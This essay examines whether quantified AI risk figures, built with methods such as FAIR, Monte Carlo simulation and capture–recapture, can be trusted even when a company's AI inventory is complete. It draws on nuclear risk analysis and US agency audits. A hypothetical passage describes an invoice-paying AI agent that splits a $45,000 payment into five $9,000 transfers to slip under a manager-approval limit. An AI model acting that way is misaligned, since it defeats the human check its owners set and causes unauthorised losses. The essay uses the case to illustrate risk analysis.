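# Whether quantified AI risk estimates deserve suspicion even when the inventory is complete

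## How a list of AI systems becomes a risk figure

An AI risk estimate is a measure of how likely an AI system is to cause harm, how much the harm would cost, or both. Companies usually express it as an annual sum of money. They make an inventory of the AI systems they build, buy or use, work out what could go wrong with each one, assign each problem a likelihood and a loss, and add up the results for the board.

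Some practitioners consider that sum trustworthy once the inventory omits no system. Kovrr, a company that sells this kind of calculation, writes that data collected automatically from a customer's systems "anchors the quantification to live data". The FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* (2026), an essay from a membership body for risk analysts, is more guarded. It argues that visibility has to come before quantification, but that a static inventory is not enough. Critics answer that the likelihoods and losses are still opinions even when the list is complete.

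Much therefore depends on where each number comes from. An observed number is one the organisation counted itself. A borrowed number comes from other organisations' experience, such as an industry survey of breach costs. A judged number is somebody's opinion, expert or otherwise. A risk figure can mix all three, and a reader who sees only the final sum of money cannot tell in what proportions.

Much of this work follows Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, a method from cybersecurity. Jackson, Raman and colleagues call it the most mature attempt so far to bring actuarial-style numbers to cyber risk in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A 2021 standard from the Open Group, an industry consortium, sets out the procedure, and a companion standard on vocabulary defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The AI version, FAIR-AIR, appears in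 the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, written by Jacqueline Lebo of Safe Security, a company that advises the institute. FAIR-AIR keeps FAIR's calculation method and adds five places to look for risk: AI tools that staff use without the company's knowledge, language models the company builds, models it hosts, models that a third party hosts for it, and attackers who use AI.

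### Listing the systems

A guide from the vendor Kovrr makes discovering which AI systems are in use the first step of any assessment. The resulting list should include tools the IT department approved and "shadow AI", which employees adopted on their own, often through free accounts. Airia, another vendor, warns against compiling the list by questionnaire, because people report what they remember or choose to disclose. It instead recommends software that monitors network traffic and browsers.

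This step produces an observed count, which an auditor can check more directly than the result of any later step. If the software finds 100 systems, the auditor can use a different tool to look for a 101st.

FAIR does not require a full inventory. Its first stage is to describe one loss, which an analyst can do for a single system without knowing about the other ninety-nine. The company needs the inventory to determine how many such descriptions to write.

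### Writing the scenarios

A scenario is one specified way a system could lead to a loss. In FAIR, it is written as a sentence in which someone or something acts on an asset, leading to an observable event that costs the owner money. Outsiders such as regulators or customers may then react in ways that add to the cost. The action can be an attack, but the Open Group also counts errors, failures and natural events.

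The FAIR Institute's *Manus AI Isn't the Risk, How You Use It Is* considers an AI agent that adjusts a company's firewall rules based on the traffic it detects. The agent could block legitimate traffic and bring down the network. It could mistakenly open a port to hostile traffic, or attackers could craft traffic that tricks it into opening one. This single inventory entry produces three risk scenarios, and another analyst might well add a fourth.

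This step requires judgement even though it produces no number yet. Under the standard, analysts select the reasonable, probable scenarios and leave out speculative ones, so they have to judge what is likely before they start estimating. They also have to decide what counts as one event. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* summarises a conference session in which Brandon Sloane, who led information security risk management at Meta, raised the case of an AI that produces an offensive joke. Sloane asked whether a loss event occurs for every person who sees it, and called this an open question for FAIR users. If 10,000 people see the joke, the frequency is either 1 or 10,000, and the cost per event has to change to match.

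### Estimating how often

Frequency is how often a scenario is expected to occur, usually per year. Under FAIR, the analyst should estimate it directly when the company has records of the same event. If records are missing or conditions have changed since, the analyst goes one level down and multiplies the number of times per year something acts against the system by the probability that such an action succeeds. The analyst can estimate that probability by comparing the attacker's skill with the strength of the defences, both on a percentile scale. According to the standard, the lower levels can be more abstract and harder to estimate without improving the analysis.

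Each estimate is a range with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The analyst should be 90% confident that the true value is inside the range, with a 5% chance that it is below and a 5% chance that it is above. To check this, the standard uses a test from Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement. The analyst imagines choosing between two bets for $1,000. The first pays if the true value is in the range, and the second pays if a spinning wheel that is 90% black and 10% red stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel should widen the range. The test matches the range to the analyst's confidence, but that confidence may be misplaced.

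The Open Group uses lost laptops to illustrate the difference between good and bad inputs. A random employee can guess how many the company loses in a year, but the IT department has records that show the observed frequency. A company without records might use a rate from its industry, and if it can't find one, it has to estimate the frequency by judgment.

Risk figures for AI scenarios tend to rest on judgement. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) points out that the public databases of software vulnerabilities do not track how often a model states falsehoods as fact or gives biased answers. Kovrr's *Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions* concedes that FAIR's difficulty with AI lies in the inputs, since AI has little loss history and the tools change from month to month. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*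 (2025) proposes filling that gap with expert judgement. Kovrr's own product relies less on judgement and more on borrowed numbers, working from the top down across all of a company's AI and using industry data and threat intelligence instead of estimating each scenario. But everyone has few AI losses to learn from, so the borrowed numbers are probably affected to some extent too.

Estimating how often employees will cause a costly leak by pasting text into a chatbot requires both the number of pastes and the share that will end in such a leak. Monitoring software can record the number of pastes, but usually not the share.

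### Estimating how much

Severity is the size of the loss when the scenario occurs. FAIR divides it into six forms: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. The analyst adds up the losses that follow directly from the event, then estimates the probability that outsiders react and what their reaction would cost.

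The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* fills in these headings for AI that a company buys from suppliers. Its items include fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, the engineering time needed to remove a compromised model, revenue lost while an automated process is down, and the research cost of leaked training data. Some of these can be estimated with much more certainty than others. A company can look up its daily revenue and its engineers' wages. It can estimate fines from those regulators have imposed on other companies, once there are enough cases. The revenue it would lose over several years because a rival obtained its data is a matter of judgement, and may be the largest item on the list.

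### Simulating many years

FAIR analysts combine the frequency and severity ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, because multiplying the two most likely values would discard the ranges. A computer simulates the coming year thousands of times. For each simulated year, it randomly draws a number of events from the frequency range, draws a loss for each event from the severity range, and adds up the losses. The output is a list of annual totals, some of them zero and a few very large.

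Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, goes through the whole process for one AI scenario, in which criminals tamper with the data behind a selection system so that it favours men over women. The inputs are assumptions for the sake of illustration:

| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' skill (percentile) | 20 | 50 | 80 |
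| Strength of defences (percentile) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Lost productivity per event | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance that fines follow | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of fines | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

After 1,000 simulated years the average annual loss came to $55,884. One year in ten fell below $30,743 and one in ten above $87,879.

Simple arithmetic gives almost the same average as the simulation. A common rule of thumb, which Enríquez also mentions, weights the most likely value four times as heavily as each extreme. By that rule, there are about 5.2 attacks a year, nearly all successful because the attackers are much stronger than the defences. Each success costs about $10,800, including the chance of fines, so the yearly average is roughly $56,000. The simulation adds the spread around the average, but no evidence about how often criminals tamper with such data. The Open Group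 tells analysts to report no more significant digits than their least precise input has, and by that standard $55,884 would be reported as $60,000.

### Reporting the result

Two summaries of the simulated years are common. The first is the expected annual loss, which is the average loss across those years. When the ranges are simple enough, it can be calculated without simulation by multiplying each scenario's frequency by its average severity and adding the results.

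If a company has 100 AI systems in its inventory, and an expert judges that each has a 1% chance per year of an incident that costs $2 million, the expected annual loss is 100 × 0.01 × $2 million = $2 million. Only the number of systems is observed. The 1% is the expert's judgment, and the $2 million cost per incident is a round figure held fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

Readers can easily mistake an average of this kind for a forecast of a typical year. The FAIR Institute's *Understanding Generative AI Risk with FAIR* gives a sample result of a 5% chance that employees leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a loss of $5 million. The expected annual loss is $250,000, but the company would lose either nothing or $5 million.

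The other common summary deals with this problem. A loss exceedance curve gives, for each level of loss, the chance that a year's total will go beyond it. If the 100 systems fail independently of one another, the company's curve has these points:

| Loss in one year | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|
| $2 million (one incident) | 63% |
| $4 million (two incidents) | 26% |
| $6 million (three incidents) | 8% |
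| $8 million (four incidents) | 2% |

So the company has a 37% chance of a year without any loss, and about a one in four chance of losing at least twice the expected amount. A finance director deciding how much cash to hold would learn more from the table than from the average. But the table depends more on the assumption that the systems fail independently. If they tended to fail together, the expected annual loss would still be $2 million, but the chances in the right-hand column would be different. FAIR's standard also assumes that its own factors are independent, and Jackson and colleagues criticise some FAIR-style models for this assumption.

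Finally, the analyst changes the inputs to reflect a proposed safeguard and reruns the calculation. The difference between the two results is the loss the safeguard should prevent, which the company can compare with the safeguard's price.

### Randomness and ignorance

Next year's loss is uncertain partly because of randomness (aleatory uncertainty), which even a perfect analyst would face, and partly because of the analyst's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates the difference with a coin. No amount of study can reveal how a single toss of a fair coin will land, but somebody who is unsure whether the coin is fair can find out by tossing it a few hundred times.

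Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that started from about 370 publications, draw the line by what more information can do. Randomness persists even under complete information: more data may improve the estimate of how widely outcomes vary, but the variation stays. Better data, better models and further research can reduce ignorance. (Kutej and Rass themselves keep the word "ignorance" for the extreme case, in which an analyst cannot even give a plausible range. The everyday sense is wider and takes in ordinary lack of knowledge too.)

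Even if a 1% annual incident rate were exactly right for the company's 100 systems, random variation would still bring no incidents in some years and three in others. The company also doesn't know the true rate, because the 1% is one expert's judgement and the real figure might be a third of that or three times as much. Completing the inventory establishes how many systems the company has, but does not by itself reduce the uncertainty about how often they fail.

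When an analyst using FAIR estimates that an event will happen between 1 and 20 times next year, the range is wide partly because the count varies by chance and partly because the analyst lacks information. The range already mixes these two sources of uncertainty, and the simulation turns it into a single curve from which a reader can't separate them.

The boundary between chance and missing knowledge also depends on the model, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes. A risk model that treats all employees alike can only treat it as chance which of them pastes a client list into a chatbot. If the model also includes who has had training, some of that uncertainty comes from information the company could have looked up.

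### Estimates of catastrophe

The phrase "AI risk estimate" also covers probabilities of catastrophes, such as somebody using AI to carry out a devastating biological or cyber attack, or people losing control of AI systems. These estimates are based on a list of scenarios rather than a company's inventory, and the losses fall on society at large.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides an attack into factors, including the probability that each tactic succeeds and the damage from each successful attack. It first estimates the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how much AI would raise each factor, using evidence such as a model's benchmark score, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their estimates into a distribution for the overall risk. The benchmark score is measured, but the step from that score to harm depends on expert judgment.

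A list of AI risk scenarios is much harder to check than a company's list of AI tools, because software can search a network for unknown tools but not for unknown scenarios. Jackson and colleagues trace the method of turning such a list into a risk estimate back to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American nuclear regulators broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. That worked because engineers could specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. Advanced AI systems have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings, so their failures are far harder to list. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and there are few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but regulators have started to ask for estimates. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers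 of the most advanced models are expected to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define.

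## What a complete inventory would contain

An inventory is complete when it includes every AI system. To estimate its risk, a company also needs complete lists of what people use each system for, the scenarios in which each system could cause a loss, the ways problems in one system could spread to another, and the consequences of each loss. Any of these lists can have gaps even when the inventory is complete.

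### A fully listed agent

Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent's inventory entry is correct in every field, including its owner, the ledger it reads, the bank account it pays from and the rule that a manager must approve any payment above $10,000. The risk team has written three scenarios: the agent pays a forged invoice, pays a genuine one twice, or reveals a supplier's bank details.

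At the end of the quarter, a supervisor tells the agent to clear the backlog. One invoice is for $45,000 of goods that never arrived, and no manager is available to review it. The agent splits it into five payments of $9,000 and sends them. The company loses $45,000 through a scenario nobody wrote down. A search for unlisted systems would have found none.

The same company's inventory could have other gaps. Customer service may start using the agent to issue refunds, a new use that a list of systems would miss. The agent may take suppliers' account numbers from a database that another AI updates from incoming email, so a criminal who fools that AI can redirect the payments. Both systems are in the inventory, but perhaps nobody recorded that one supplies data to the other. Systems that run on the same vendor's model are also linked, since a fault in that model can disable all of them. The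 team may also have counted the $45,000 but not the weeks its accountants then spend checking every other payment.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, have disagreed over whether each use of an AI system needs its own inventory entry. GAO's audit of the IRS, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discusses an entry that described a tool for choosing which tax returns to audit for research. Two other business units had since started using the tool to pick taxpayers to audit for noncompliance, so one entry covered three uses. The IRS saw no need to split the entry because the goals were similar. GAO disagreed because the units deal with different taxpayers and each use may carry its own risks.

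### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave an influential account of what a risk analysis has to list. In their view it answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gets one answer to each question, which makes a triplet, and the risk is the set of all the triplets:

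R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability, and xᵢ is the damage it would do. The two engineers disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They preferred to plot what companies now call a loss exceedance curve.

They then refined the definition by replacing each pᵢ with a curve that shows how strongly the analyst believes in each possible frequency, since nobody knows exactly how often a scenario occurs.

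The formula has no term for the number of systems, so even with a complete inventory the analyst has to supply all three parts of every triplet.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Nuclear regulators divide an analyst's uncertainty into three kinds, according to which part of the calculation it affects. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the Reactor Safety Study.

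Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into the calculation, such as how often a pump fails. It can be large because most of the failures are rare and data on them are scarce. Analysts carry it through to the result, much as FAIR does with its ranges. For the company with 100 AI systems, doubt about whether the incident rate is 1% is parameter uncertainty.

Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the calculation. It arises when experts have several ways to represent something and no consensus on which is right. For example, reactor experts have no agreed model of how a coolant pump's seals behave once they lose cooling. Analysts usually pick one assumption and check how much the result changes under the others. A company makes this kind of assumption when it treats its 100 systems as failing independently. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that the line between parameter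 and model uncertainty is not sharp, since changing a number can amount to a small change in the model.

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the analysis leaves out. Analysts may knowingly omit earthquakes, or accidents while a reactor is shut down, because they lack the method or resources to assess them, or because they believe these events add negligible risk. Other omissions are unknown because nobody has recognised that the failure is possible.

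Analysts can deal with a known omission by extending the model or by calculating an upper limit. If a company leaves out 12 translation tools, and none could cost more than $5,000 a year, the omission adds at most $60,000 a year. But nobody can calculate such a limit for failures they haven't thought of, so the regulator relies on safety margins and on monitoring the plant after the decision.

A complete inventory removes one source of completeness uncertainty, the possibility that a system has been left out. It may also improve the estimates of some parameters, such as the number of employees who use a chatbot. It does not supply missing scenarios, links or consequences, or resolve any doubt about whether the systems fail independently.

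In a conference address, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that "stands out over all others". Much of what Garrick found missing was already known: accidents that involve several reactors on one site, damaged roads and power lines, contaminated land, and the course of recovery. These are gaps in links and consequences more than in equipment. Garrick thought that analysts knew how to include most of them but left them out because regulations did not require them. Garrick also described a gap in understanding that better records of the plant's valves would not have closed. Unit 1 at Fukushima lost its ability to remove heat in 2011, according to Garrick, because people had not fully understood how the valves' safety logic would work under degraded conditions.

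### The list that is never finished

Kaplan and Garrick describe, and then answer, a more radical objection from critics of the Reactor Safety Study. The critics argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so something is always missing. However careful the analysts were, the critics would worry about scenarios the analysts had not thought of and never trust the result.

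Kaplan and Garrick reply that a country that decides against reactors has to do something else, and the risk analysis of that alternative will also be incomplete. Incompleteness therefore can't by itself count in favour of one option over another. The same applies to the manufacturer, which would otherwise have clerks paying its invoices, because nobody has a complete list of what clerks can do wrong. This is right as far as it goes, but some lists are less complete than others. Companies have a much longer record of clerks' mistakes and frauds than of agents'.

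They also proposed adding one more category to the formula, s_(N+1), which contains every scenario not on the list. This makes the set logically complete, so people can ask what probability the "other" category deserves instead of asking what the analyst has not thought of. They always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. If something had, analysts would have given it its own entry. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then determines how far an uneventful record should lower the estimate.

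How much this achieves depends on the length of the record. Suppose two analysts estimate how often an unlisted scenario will occur with a new agent. The pessimist starts with an average of once in 10 years and the optimist with once in 100. If both describe their uncertainty about the frequency with an exponential distribution, then T years without an event change an estimate of once in w years to once in w + T years.

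| Years without an unlisted event | Pessimist's estimate | Optimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | once in 10 years | once in 100 years |
| 1 | once in 11 years | once in 101 years |
| 100 | once in 110 years | once in 200 years |
| 1,000 | once in 1,010 years | once in 1,100 years |

A hundred similar reactors accumulate 1,000 reactor-years of experience in a decade, and by then the analysts' starting estimates hardly matter. After one year with an agent, their estimates still differ by a factor of about nine. The company could pool its experience with other companies' if their agents are similar, but an update to the underlying model may make even its own record less relevant.

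Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same information must assess a risk the same way. On that view, the pessimist and the optimist must have different background knowledge. But it is hard to say what knowledge would settle the starting estimate for things nobody has thought of. Intuition may be unreliable here, since in experiments with fault trees, people underestimated how much a list left out.

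The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because whenever an unlisted scenario happens, analysts add it to the list and the "other" category returns to zero events. The record would therefore show zero whether surprises in a field are rare or come every month. The number of times an event has forced analysts to add an entry, over a given period, would be a better guide. The calculation also covers only frequency. The triplet includes damage too, and a record without events gives no indication of how much damage the first one will do.

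An "other" category makes the allowance for missing scenarios visible, which is better than leaving it at zero without comment. For a new AI system, the number assigned to it is still mostly a judgement.

### A systematic scenario list for AI

The "other" category is so hard to fill in that the obvious response is to make it smaller. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to do this for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They think current assessments test a few well-known dangers and leave it unclear why those were chosen.

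The method starts with the AI system rather than with familiar harms. The assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its domain knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). For each aspect, the assessor looks for hazards and traces the causal steps that could lead from each one to harm in society. The assessor then places likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

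In the invoice example, the capabilities would include making several payments in a row, and the affordances would include a bank account with a $10,000 limit. An assessor who considers the two together has a fair chance of thinking of split payments, which someone who starts from a list of common frauds may miss.

The written record lets others see which headings the assessor considered and challenge what is under them. It doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, because the method samples hazards under each heading instead of listing them all, and the taxonomy could lack a heading. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that "no current methodology can provide complete safety guarantees".

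Like Jackson and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues consider AI harder to assess than ordinary machinery. Their further reason is that engineers can break a power grid down into generators, lines and transformers and combine the failure rates of the parts, but nobody can yet do this with a neural network. Tests don't make up for this, because they show only that a system can do at least as much as it did in the test. For dangers that nobody has foreseen, they recommend continuing to look for new ways a system could fail and leaving an ample buffer in the risk estimate, much as the nuclear regulator relies on safety margins.

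### Estimating the number of unseen systems

An auditor can show that an inventory is incomplete by finding one unlisted system, but no search can prove that it is complete. A company can still estimate how many systems are missing using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake.

Suppose the company searches its purchase records and finds 80 AI systems. It then monitors its network and finds 60, of which 48 are among the 80 it already had. The network search thus caught 48 of 80 known systems, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all systems, and it caught 60, there must be 100. In general, when two searches find n₁ and n₂ systems with m in common, the estimated total is

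N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different systems, so about 8 remain unseen. The usual formula gives this estimate a standard error of about 4, so the number unseen could plausibly be anything from 0 to 16.

The estimate also requires that staff match the two lists correctly and that the company not add or retire systems between the searches. If staff fail to recognise eight of the shared systems because the lists use different names, m drops to 40 and the estimated total rises to 120.

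The most fragile assumption is that the searches are independent, so that a system which escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the other. Imagine that the company has 50 more AI systems inside services it buys. The vendors run them on their own computers and the contracts never mention AI, so neither the purchase records nor the network traffic reveals them. The searches still find 80 and 60 systems with 48 in common, and the estimate is still 100. The true total is 150, and 58 systems are unseen instead of 8. Nothing in the three counts would warn the company. It would have to use a search that can detect such systems, for example by asking every vendor. (Searches that specialise in different systems cause the opposite error. They have few finds in common, which makes the estimate too high.)

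The IRS had a similar system. A company called ID.me verified taxpayers' identities for the agency, partly with biometric technology. The officials in charge of the contract told GAO they had not known that ID.me used AI, so they could not have reported it when the agency asked for entries. Searching the contracts for keywords might not have helped either. Procurement officials explained that contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology. Asking staff and searching contracts can therefore both miss the same kind of system.

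A company could try the same arithmetic on scenarios by having two teams write separate lists. But teams with similar training are likely to overlook similar things. Scenarios also have no natural unit to count. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a scenario such as "pipe break" is a category covering breaks of many sizes. The overlap between two lists therefore depends on how finely each team divides its scenarios.

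### How complete real inventories are

US federal agencies provide some of the best evidence, because the law requires most of them to publish AI inventories and auditors check the results. They count "use cases", each of which is one application of AI to a particular need and may involve several models. Agencies reported about 3,600 use cases for 2025, up 70% in a year, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

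Early inventories were poor. GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use case they listed. Two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI.

The IRS audit gives a better idea of how many entries can be missing. The agency's first public list, in August 2022, had 10 use cases. GAO found another 43 that had begun before then but entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. By that count, the first list held about a fifth of the use cases under way, although part of the gap comes from later changes in what agencies had to report.

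By June 2025 the inventory had grown to 126 use cases, but GAO still found omissions. The unit that investigates tax crimes had left out tools that gather online information for building criminal cases, and it planned to submit seven more entries. Seven is a minimum, because nobody had examined thousands of the agency's contracting documents. Of the 126 listed entries, 62 had at least one defect, and more than a quarter did not state what benefit the agency expected.

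Two of GAO's findings suggest that no inventory stays complete for long. The IRS began 84 of its use cases in the three years to June 2025, or 28 a year. At that pace, a list that was complete when compiled would lack about 14 entries six months later. The definition of AI also changes. Federal guidance covered every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024, so an incomplete list could become complete without any change to its entries.

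*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General, reports that the department's inventory listed 82 operational use cases. The department had compiled it solely by asking the owners once a year, so the inspectors could not verify that it was complete. Of the 82 use cases, 73 had gone into operation without the required security authorisation and were absent from the department's security register. Even a system on the inventory may therefore not have had the assessment that a risk figure would need.

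The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* recommends that the agency adopt policies to ensure it reports every year. Gaps also occur in inventories of ordinary information systems. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) found incomplete and outdated records in the Justice Department's inventory, though most of the deficiencies were minor.

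These agencies relied heavily on staff to report their own systems, so a company with good discovery software may do better. Surveys of workers suggest how much unapproved use the software would have to find. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66% of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools that their employers ban.

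Both figures count people rather than tools, so if every worker at a company uses the same banned chatbot, the company's inventory is missing only one entry. But if people use a banned tool on a personal phone, software that monitors the company's devices and network will probably miss it.

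## The argument that full visibility makes the figure trustworthy

Practitioners who argue for full visibility do not claim that a complete inventory is enough by itself. Kovrr's *AI Risk Quantification (AIRQ)* comes closest. It promises to calibrate exposure to the AI systems it discovers, "producing defensible enterprise-level numbers", but those numbers also depend on the company's safeguards and business context. Kovrr's *AI Risk Visibility* (2025) calls visibility only "the first step toward oversight". *Project Zero for AI Governance*, a guide from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says "The core challenge is not inventory; it is traceability", by which it means being able to reconstruct what an AI did and defend it.

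The fuller case, put together from several sources, has five premises:

1. Unseen systems are a main source of error. JetStream, a security vendor, writes: "You are unable to Measure or Manage a system you never listed." FairNow's *AI Risk Registry* warns: "Without a complete AI inventory, risk exposure goes unchecked."
2. Telemetry, meaning data collected automatically from browsers, devices, networks and accounts, replaces opinion about exposure with observation. Kovrr's *Quantifying the Risk of Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) holds that quantification is "only as good as the data feeding it", and that figures based on annual questionnaires "decay the moment they finish".
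3. Loss data from many companies calibrate the frequencies and severities that no single company could count for itself.
4. Ranges state whatever doubt remains. Jack Jones, who created FAIR, argues in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones Talks Cyber Risk Measurement Best Practices at RSA Conference 2023* that "data scarcity is never a legitimate argument for not doing quantitative risk measurement".
5. Anyone who rejects the figure still relies on a judgement, only an unstated one. "You can't avoid measurement", Jones writes in the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing?*

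Most of these sources have something to sell. Kovrr and FairNow sell software that finds or records AI systems. INFORMS, a society for operations research, lists Jones as both chairman of the FAIR Institute and co-founder of RiskLens, which sold FAIR software. The institute advertises FAIR training on its pages.

Kovrr and Jones also disagree about how much data a company needs. Kovrr recommends a continuous feed from every source an AI agent might touch. In *Attacking FAIR*, Jones replies to rival vendors that additional data bring diminishing returns, and that buyers can't see how a proprietary model reaches its results.

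### How much error a missing system causes

Suppose the company with 100 AI systems had missed eight of them. At a 1% incident rate and $2 million per incident, it would have estimated its expected annual loss at $1.84 million instead of $2 million, an error of 8%. But if the true rate could be anywhere from a third of 1% to 3%, the true expected loss could be anywhere from about $670,000 to $6 million. Finding the eight systems would correct the 8% error but would not reduce the uncertainty about the incident rate.

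The first premise is much stronger when the inventory is poor. The IRS's first list included about a fifth of the use cases under way, so a total based on it might have been too low by a factor of five. Which systems are missing also matters, because one unlisted agent with access to a bank account could add more risk than seven unlisted translation tools.

Some risk figures can be calculated without an inventory. If 1.5% of companies file an insurance claim each year, that rate already includes claims caused by systems nobody had listed. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) notes that insurers often price cyber policies on a few objective factors, such as revenue and industry, together with expert judgement. Kovrr also works from the top down, using the inventory mainly to adjust an industry-wide rate to one company. That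 adjustment improves the figure only if what telemetry observes predicts losses.

### Whether observed exposure predicts losses

In cybersecurity, security ratings do correlate with later incidents. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested the ratings of Bitsight, which scores organisations' security from what is visible over the internet. The resulting study, *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, compares each organisation's rating at the start of a year with the attacks it reported to insurers during that year. It covers 12,000 organisations from 2018 to 2021, and 2.35% of the company-years had an incident. Bitsight had no access to the claims.

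Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports similar results from the insurer Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders. A review of 18 studies, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), adds results from other insurers and from academics.

| Feature of the company | Source | Times as likely to have an incident or claim |
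|---|---|---|
| Lowest of five bands of security rating, against the highest | Marsh McLennan | 4.8 |
| Remote desktop access open to the internet | Help Net Security | 3 to 8 |
| VPN login page open to the internet | Help Net Security | 3 to 4 |
| No hardening of systems (such as closing unneeded entry points) | *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* | 5.6 |
| Software that its maker no longer supports | *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* | 3.7 |
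| No multi-factor login | *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* | 1.4 |

These differences are large and useful to an insurer with thousands of policies, but they are less useful to a single company. In Marsh McLennan's data, the best-rated organisations must have had an incident rate no higher than the 2.35% average, so even the worst-rated had at most about an 11% chance of an incident per year. Roughly nine in ten of the worst-rated would get through the year without one.

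Some of the best predictors also require no telemetry. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web-hosting providers in which the number of addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained another 3%. Other predictors lie outside the company. Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure* reports that pressure from attackers was a stronger signal of damage than the company's own exposure.

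A simple comparison can even make security measures look harmful. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistics can associate more security spending with more compromises. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found that among 993 Israeli firms, those with more precautions had more incidents, partly because many had bought the precautions after an attack.

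To correct for the timing, Gandal and colleagues used a 2017 government security directive, because firms that had fully implemented it had probably taken their precautions before the year the survey asked about. They estimate that six basic precautions reduce the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms. The gap in the raw data is much smaller, as 42% of the firms that fully implemented the directive had an incident, compared with 49% of the others. The method attributes this gap to the precautions in the survey, so it overstates their effect if the firms that followed the directive were also more careful in other ways. An "incident" also includes failed attacks that the firm had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported harm.

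One result supports the vendors' preference for measurement over questionnaires. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers running threat-detection software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. A questionnaire that asks only whether the company has such software would not capture that share, which telemetry can measure.

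But some numbers lack a comparison group. The insurer At-Bay found that attackers got in through remote access services in 87% of its 2025 ransomware claims, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. If 87% of all policyholders use such services, the figure is no evidence that those users are at greater risk.

All of this evidence concerns cyberattacks. It makes it plausible that observable features of AI systems, such as how many agents can make payments without approval, will predict AI losses too, but it doesn't show which features matter or by how much.

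### What loss data can calibrate

Cyber insurers can calculate an expected loss from counts, without having to judge the inputs. Coalition's claims frequency was 1.54% in 2025 and its average claim was $116,000, so the average policyholder's expected annual loss was about $1,800.

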